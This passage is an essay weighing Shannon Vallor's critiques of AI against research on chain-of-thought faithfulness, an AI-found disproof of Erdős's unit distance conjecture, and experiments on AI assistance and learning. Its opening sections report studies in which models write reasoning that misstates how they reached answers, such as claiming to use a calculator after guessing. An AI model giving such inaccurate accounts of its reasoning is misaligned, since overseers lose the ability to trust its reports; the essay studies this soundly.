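Vallor also told Nautilus that when asked how it reached a conclusion, a model makes up a chain of thought that soon breaks down under questioning. "It's entirely post hoc," she said. In her Edinburgh lecture, she had compared a model to a robot that is catapulted to the top of a mountain and, when asked about its route, describes a path it never climbed.

This was a good description of a chatbot that explains itself after answering. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought before the answer, so the steps can at least influence the result, and researchers have since tested whether they do.

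Some findings closely match the catapult. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that Anthropic's researchers compared the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote with a map of its internal computation. The two sometimes agreed, but on one harder problem the model wrote that it had used a calculator when it had only guessed.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how often this kind of mismatch depends on the difficulty of the question. They gave two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, multiple-choice questions from two tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond asks graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At successive points in each chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

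- A probe, which is a small program trained on the model's internal activity, guessed the answer from that activity.
- The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once.
- A second AI model read only the text so far and reported whether it pointed to an answer.

If the probe can predict the model's answer long before a reader could, the model is writing as though it were still undecided. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, its confidence, as measured by the probe, was over 90 percent from the start. It still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

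Boppana and colleagues then compared how quickly the probe and the reader improved as the text grew longer. A difference near zero means that they improved at similar rates, as expected if the model was using the written steps to reach its answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the difficult science questions. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, a weaker contrast in the same direction. In one question about the programming language Python, DeepSeek-R1 started with an answer that suited an older version, identified the difference in step 38, and changed its text and its internal prediction at about the same time.

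In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied models trained to follow instructions. Before the models wrote any reasoning, probes could predict their final answers with a score above 0.9 on most tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prediction alone does not prove that a model uses the information a probe reads, so the researchers also pushed the internal activity in the direction the probe had found. The models often changed their answers. In those cases the early commitment helped to cause the answer, and the written reasoning justified it.

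*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes another test, which needs no access to a model's internals. The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which one reverses the other, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. They collected ten answers to each question from 15 leading models and one base model. When asked whether India's Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, an Argentine salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly about the hemispheres and said no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often said no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

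Systematic contradictions of this sort affected 13.49 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04 percent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that low rates do not prove the written steps are accurate, because a model can be consistent and still misdescribe how it works.

Vallor was right that a model's account of its reasoning may be fiction, and she said so before most of this evidence existed. But "entirely" was too strong for reasoning models, whose steps seem to matter most when the problem is hard.

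The evidence is also a problem for the idea of meta-mimicry. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that between 30 and 60 percent of the steps in several open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions, and that a model in another study could benefit from writing meaningless dots. If dots can help, the model's success cannot come only from imitating how people write out their thoughts, and its internal computation must also contribute. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta that he thinks this computation is "approximate retrieval" from the training data, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. His position is similar to Vallor's, but he offers it as a working hypothesis.

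### "Rear-view mirrors" and the mathematics of 2026

Vallor made her boldest claim about what AI can do in *In a Mirror, Dimly*, her October 2024 lecture, where she called AI systems "rear-view mirrors" that "predict only what was already there in the training data". As evidence, she described asking models for styles of art that nobody had yet invented and getting bio-sculpture and multi-sensory art, which already exist. She anticipated the objection that models have randomness built in, and answered that turning up the temperature only draws on a wider spread of past data and produces "a slightly wilder guess".

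Her art question was a hard test for the models, since most people would also answer it with a variation on something familiar. Her account of randomness is correct for a single word, but over a long text, familiar words can combine into something new. A model that chooses between two plausible continuations at each of 100 points can produce about 10^30 texts, nearly all of which nobody has written. Most will be worthless, so the important thing is the system's ability to find the good ones. Training that rewards correct solutions is designed to improve that ability.

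Open problems in mathematics are a strict test of whether AI can reason, because their proofs cannot already be in the training data. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Three points can form an equilateral triangle with three such pairs, and two of these triangles sharing a side have four points and five pairs. For large *n*, Erdős arranged the points in a suitably scaled square grid and got about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it a fixed amount above 1.

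In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong by finding arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Nine mathematicians then simplified the proof and obtained a δ of about 6 × 10^-38, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Even a δ this small refutes the conjecture, because it stays fixed as *n* grows.

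In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) call the original AI proof completely valid and say that people significantly improved it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine co-authors, wrote that he spent the evening after hearing the news "adjusting my world view". Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt, another co-author, said this was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

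The result is hard to reconcile with the rear-view mirror metaphor because most experts believed the opposite. If a system reproduced the most probable view in the literature, its output would have been that the grid was essentially the best arrangement. The proof did use existing tools. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers *a* + *bi* with whole *a* and *b*, and the new construction uses larger number systems of the same family, called number fields. According to the newsletter Natural 20, Will Sawin, also one of the nine, observed that people who had tried number fields tended to keep the field fixed and vary the primes, whereas the AI in effect kept the primes fixed and let the field grow.

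A second system later took a similar route. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a group of agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on the problem for 15 rounds without internet access and produced a 22-page draft with the same central architecture. The similarity between the two systems' approaches suggests that the necessary ideas were already in the literature, although mathematicians had not combined them in 80 years.

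Vallor said in the lecture that AI tools "can't actually think their way out of a paper bag" unless the training data already contained a bag of that shape. Taken literally, that is now false. Replying that the models only recombined known methods would no longer distinguish them from people, because most human mathematics does this too.

A narrower version of her claim is easier to defend. In the lecture she also talked about artists who abandon their own style, citizens who invent a new politics, and people who make something important by choosing it. Erdős posed the unit distance problem and other mathematicians agreed that it mattered, so solving it does not show that a model can decide which questions are worth asking.

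Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also sees a weakness in how AI models handle new situations. He has argued that they "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that there are no easy fixes, The Yale Review reports.

Poor generalization is close to what Vallor described, since a model that relies on familiar examples will struggle with problems unlike them. But the disproof of Erdős's conjecture shows that learning from past data does not make new ideas impossible. Mathematics may suit the models unusually well, though, because a proof is either correct or not, which gives developers a convenient signal for training, as Quanta Magazine explains. A new style of art or a new kind of politics cannot be checked that way. Vallor is not known to have commented publicly on the disproof.

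## Lectures and conversations on human agency, October 2024 to 2026

Vallor's inaugural lecture also makes an argument about how AI affects its users that does not depend on whether models can produce anything new. A person who hands every problem to a machine gets no practice at solving problems, even if the machine can solve one that no one else could.

### Thinking as a skill

Vallor starts from the "space of reasons", the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's phrase for the shared activity of giving, asking for and weighing reasons. In her view, thinking is an activity that needs room, just as moving a limb does. Someone deciding whether judges should serve fixed terms has to imagine several positions, test them against objections and back out of the ones that fail. Questions keep that room open, which is why philosophers since Socrates have asked so many. Vallor admits that this is also one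 reason they are "super irritating".

Vallor objects that chatbots are too ready with answers. A user who wants to know what *Moby-Dick* is about, or how to repair a damaged friendship, gets a confident reply almost at once. Chatbots rarely reply "I'm not sure" or "why don't you tell me?" unless the user has asked for that kind of response. She says that developers could design AI to keep questions open, and that some people have the skill and time to set up a model that way themselves. But most companies and governments buy these tools to save effort.

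In 1911 the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that civilization advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. Vallor thinks he was right about mathematical techniques, which free the mind for harder questions. A tool that imitates the result of any train of thought can take over the harder questions too, so people now have to decide which thinking to keep doing themselves.

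Vallor's image of a robot catapulted onto a mountain top is also about practice. Someone who rides on the robot's back reaches the summit but learns nothing about climbing. That person will be helpless on the next mountain, which may be one that nobody has climbed or that the catapult misses.

Moral deskilling is the loss of skill in moral judgement. A man who asks a chatbot how to apologize to a friend may get good advice, but he skips working out what he did wrong and how it looked to her, which would have helped him the next time.

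The mountain comparison makes this loss look more certain than it is. People have always taken advice from friends, priests and newspaper columnists, and anyone who weighs the advice before following it is still practising. Deskilling occurs only when people stop weighing it, and Vallor gave no figures in the lecture on how often that happens. She relied on an article in *The Atlantic* about students at elite colleges who, according to their professors, cannot get through a book. This evidence consists of the professors' impressions, and Vallor said that teachers had been worrying about the problem for some time.

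Vallor expects the market to make matters worse, because training people to think is a long-term investment that "makes nobody a quick buck". Employees who think are also inconvenient, because they may decide that their employer has misframed the problem or that the most profitable solution is unethical. She says an AI tool will not question the task. In fact, chatbots do refuse some requests, though their developers largely decide which ones.

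Vallor told Nautilus an anecdote that shows why she values the process as well as the result. When she once told a leader in AGI that justice has no mathematical solution, he answered, "I think that just means you're bad at math." She had explained that people have to deliberate and negotiate because their values conflict and no single scale can measure them all.

### Boredom and choice

The second half of the lecture is about time. Ortega y Gasset, from whom Vallor takes the idea of self-making, described a human being as a kind of engineer. Vallor explains that people decide at every moment how much of their past to carry forward, and that keeping everything the same is also a decision. They make these decisions together as well as alone, for example when they change their politics.

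Vallor gives her own childhood as an example. She was an only child and often bored, so she tried to learn her mother's guitar, climbed a big rock, invented a computer game, and opened her father's dusty Bible to find out what it was about. None of these had mattered to her before. They came to matter because she chose them, and she learned even from those she later dropped that she was "free to make things matter". She thinks phones and chatbots now fill the empty time in which people make such choices. She compares modern life to the video game Tetris, in which blocks fall faster and faster and the player must leave no gaps.

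This is the most personal part of her case and the hardest to test. A bored child may just watch television, and Vallor grants that people filled their time with distractions long before the digital age. But the passage explains why better AI would not reassure her. A program that always suggested an excellent hobby would give a child even less reason to find one alone.

### Questions after the lecture

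A doctoral student working on decolonising Western theories of knowledge asked whether AI could help, given that its answers tend to be Eurocentric. Vallor said yes, as long as it only helped. A lecturer can ask a chatbot to decolonise a syllabus and receive a plausible reading list without deciding what decolonising means or why it matters.

As a general rule, she thinks each use of AI needs a reason good enough to warrant the energy it uses and "letting go of this work and handing it over to a machine", though she does not think people must resist all uses. She also objects that companies trained most of these tools on copyrighted work without permission or payment. AlphaFold is easily justified, because it solved a problem that could have taken people decades or centuries, and the solution will save lives.

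The rule is easy to apply to AlphaFold and to a syllabus that a lecturer could revise without AI. It is harder to apply to someone who can write a letter to a landlord in a second language, but only slowly and badly. It also combines objections that don't always apply together. A small model trained on licensed text would largely meet the objections about energy and copyright, leaving only the question of whether the person ought to do the work.

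Another audience member asked who should be paid if a song generated from many artists' work became a hit. Vallor's first priority was funding for living musicians. After that, she suggested that artists who agreed to the use of their work could take a single licence fee, so that nobody would need to trace each contribution later. Under this arrangement, the artists would earn nothing extra from the hit. She also suggested collective ownership of data that the public has paid for, and objected to companies selling publicly funded science back to the public as products.

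The last question was about universities that sell AI courses to students who hope to join technology companies, which then sell products to universities. Vallor answered that universities should fund AI research on health, the environment, corruption and human trafficking. She said that a few large companies were buying up the experts and hoarding the chips that such research needs. She also said that universities had to defend their independence, but didn't explain how they could do so without chips.

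### Later appearances

Three weeks before the inaugural lecture, Vallor had described a more hopeful use for the mirror at an event in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. According to Radboud Reflects' *Reclaiming Our Humanity in Times of AI* (2024), she showed pictures of Prudence, whom artists often paint looking into a mirror as a sign of self-knowledge. She said that AI amplifies people's biases, which makes them obvious and puts the responsibility for them back on people. On this view, AI can help people exercise judgement, provided they look at its output critically.

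In February 2025, Vallor discussed wisdom on the psychology podcast *On Wisdom*. According to the episode notes, one host wondered whether technology could make people wiser and not just more efficient. The conversation also covered what it means to align machines with human values. The hosts' reading list includes *Moral Machines: From Value Alignment to Embodied Virtue*, a 2020 chapter by Vallor and the ethicist Wendell Wallach. The subtitle fits her account of practical wisdom. Developers can train a model on values that people have already expressed, but practical wisdom includes knowing when to revise those values.

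Early in 2025 she also lectured in Cambridge on the metaphor of code. She told Darwin College beforehand that she would challenge three ways people use it to understand themselves: as rule-followers, as a cipher to crack, and as a machine that runs a program and copies itself. She thinks people have lost more than they have gained from these comparisons. A related lecture in Edinburgh on 5 March addressed how people might remake the aims of modern computing "in the service of humane futures", according to the announcement in CRITIQUE's *Decoding Humanity* (2024).

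The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics reports that Vallor, speaking at Santa Clara on 29 April 2025, objected to saying that AI "thinks" or "hallucinates", and preferred "calculates" and "fabricates". "Calculates" is more neutral than "thinks", but "fabricates" is an odd choice. A person who fabricates evidence usually means to deceive, so the word can also suggest a mind.

Vallor's lecture at Fifth Avenue Presbyterian Church in New York on 28 September 2025 repeated much of the Edinburgh text, but Ferguson (2025), in *Reflections on 'the AI mirror'*, reports a new example. Vallor said that if people in the 1600s had asked language models to deliver justice, the models would never have demanded the liberation of women and slaves, and could not even have questioned the divine right of kings.

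This makes her point about time easy to grasp, but history counts against the strong version of it. Marie de Gournay published a defence of the equality of men and women in 1622, the English Parliament put its king on trial in 1649, and Quakers in Pennsylvania petitioned against slavery in 1688. A model trained on the century's writing would have contained such arguments. The more realistic danger is that it would have given the majority's view by default, and that people who relied on it would seldom have encountered dissenting views.

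In her abstract for PhilTech Talks in November 2025, Vallor grouped cognitive deskilling with harms as severe as delusions, psychological breakdowns and suicides. She called AI companies' proposed technical remedies insufficient and wanted "stronger medicine". But these harms may have different causes, so evidence that chatbot users lose practice at arithmetic is not evidence that chatbots cause delusions.

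According to the PhilEvents listing, her Boston College lecture in February 2026 was also to draw on *A Secular Age*, in which the philosopher Charles Taylor asks how belief in God changed from something almost everyone in the West took for granted into one option among several. Her April conversation for the Green European Foundation was titled "Shaping AI, Shaping Ourselves", which links the future of AI to Ortega's task of self-making.

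### What Vallor wants from AI

Vallor told Nautilus that AI still has huge applications in medicine, energy and agriculture, and that she wants it to advance in ways that people have "wisely selected and steered and governed". She recommended smaller models and smaller, better datasets, telling the Edinburgh Futures Institute that they could do much of the useful work with less damage to the climate. Better data would also help with bias. Companies now suppress one prejudiced output and then find another, which she compared to Whac-A-Mole.

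Vallor wants firm regulation, whereas most companies prefer to regulate themselves. She told Darwin College that researchers had already produced "a large body of immediately actionable recommendations" and that governments lacked the political will to use them. She cited the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where she saw no interest in serious governance. When she was growing up, people said they would never see same-sex marriage, and its arrival gives her hope. In these conversations she does not say which uses a law should forbid or who should enforce it.

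In December 2024 Vallor told Nautilus that many artists had come to hate AI because companies had exploited their work. She thought their reasons entirely legitimate, but worried that the anger would spread into a general distrust of using AI to solve any problem. She did not want people to set humanity against technology, because making tools is part of being human.

By September 2025 she was more welcoming. She told Fifth Avenue Presbyterian Church that artists, writers and teachers were already putting up "massive resistance", and asked whether the movement would grow fast enough to counter industry and government. The two positions are compatible if the movement rejects only some tools and demands better ones. But a movement large enough to change the industry may not remain that selective, which was her worry in 2024.

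### Experiments on persistence and learning

In the same church interview, Vallor said that many people "are already losing" their ability to think, act and judge freely. Researchers can test part of that claim. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States.

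In the first experiment, everyone received 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They removed GPT-5 without warning for the last three problems. The control group worked alone throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

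The second experiment repeated the first but added a preliminary test, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The table gives the results for the final three problems, which both groups had to solve without AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, after using AI | Correct, control | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control |
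|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with preliminary test | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on the preliminary test, which removed similar shares of both groups. The difference in correct answers shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

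How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. This fits Vallor's account well, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect who they were. The 37 who said they had not used the AI solved 89 percent, well above the control group, who had no AI to use. This suggests that the more able or motivated participants were the ones who chose not to use it.

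Liu and colleagues say that they studied only 10 to 15 minutes of use, tested people immediately afterwards, and do not know whether the effect lasts. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so some people may have skipped problems because effort earned them no extra money. The control group had also just practised on a dozen problems that many in the AI group had not really worked on. The experiments support Vallor's claim that ready answers remove practice, but they do not show that adults lose skills they have had for years, and no participant had to make a moral decision.

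A trial in Sierra Leone had the opposite result with a different kind of tool. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an eight-week test of Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that favours guiding questions over solutions. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes, and researchers randomly chose half the classes to use the feature in about half their lessons. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up.

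Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the other classes, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice as large as the estimate. Google was testing its own product, though it registered its plan in advance and hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. The AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials, lists 1,423 students in the balanced panel, which normally means those with results from both the first and last tests.

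Gemini posed guiding questions in 76 percent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2 percent. Ghahramani (2026) reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that students' requests for solutions fell from 25 percent of queries in the first week to 10 percent in the last. This drop suggests that using a chatbot does not always make people less willing to think.

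The two studies are compatible because Liu and colleagues gave people working alone a program that would answer any question, while the students in Sierra Leone had a teacher, a partner and a program that mostly asked questions. Google and Fab AI consider the teachers' work as essential as Gemini. Because the other classes had ordinary lessons, the trial cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the lesson plan. It also measured mathematics scores, not whether students would persist without help.

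The trial supports Vallor's remark in the lecture that developers could design AI to keep the space of reasons open. It is also some evidence against her claim that the market does not want such tools, because Google, one of the companies she criticized by name, built this one. But Google offers Guided Learning alongside a chatbot that will give the answer, and students with a deadline and no teacher present may well prefer that. Students who were already good at mathematics also gained the most from the trial, so the people with the most to lose from skipping practice may be the hardest for a better tutor to help.
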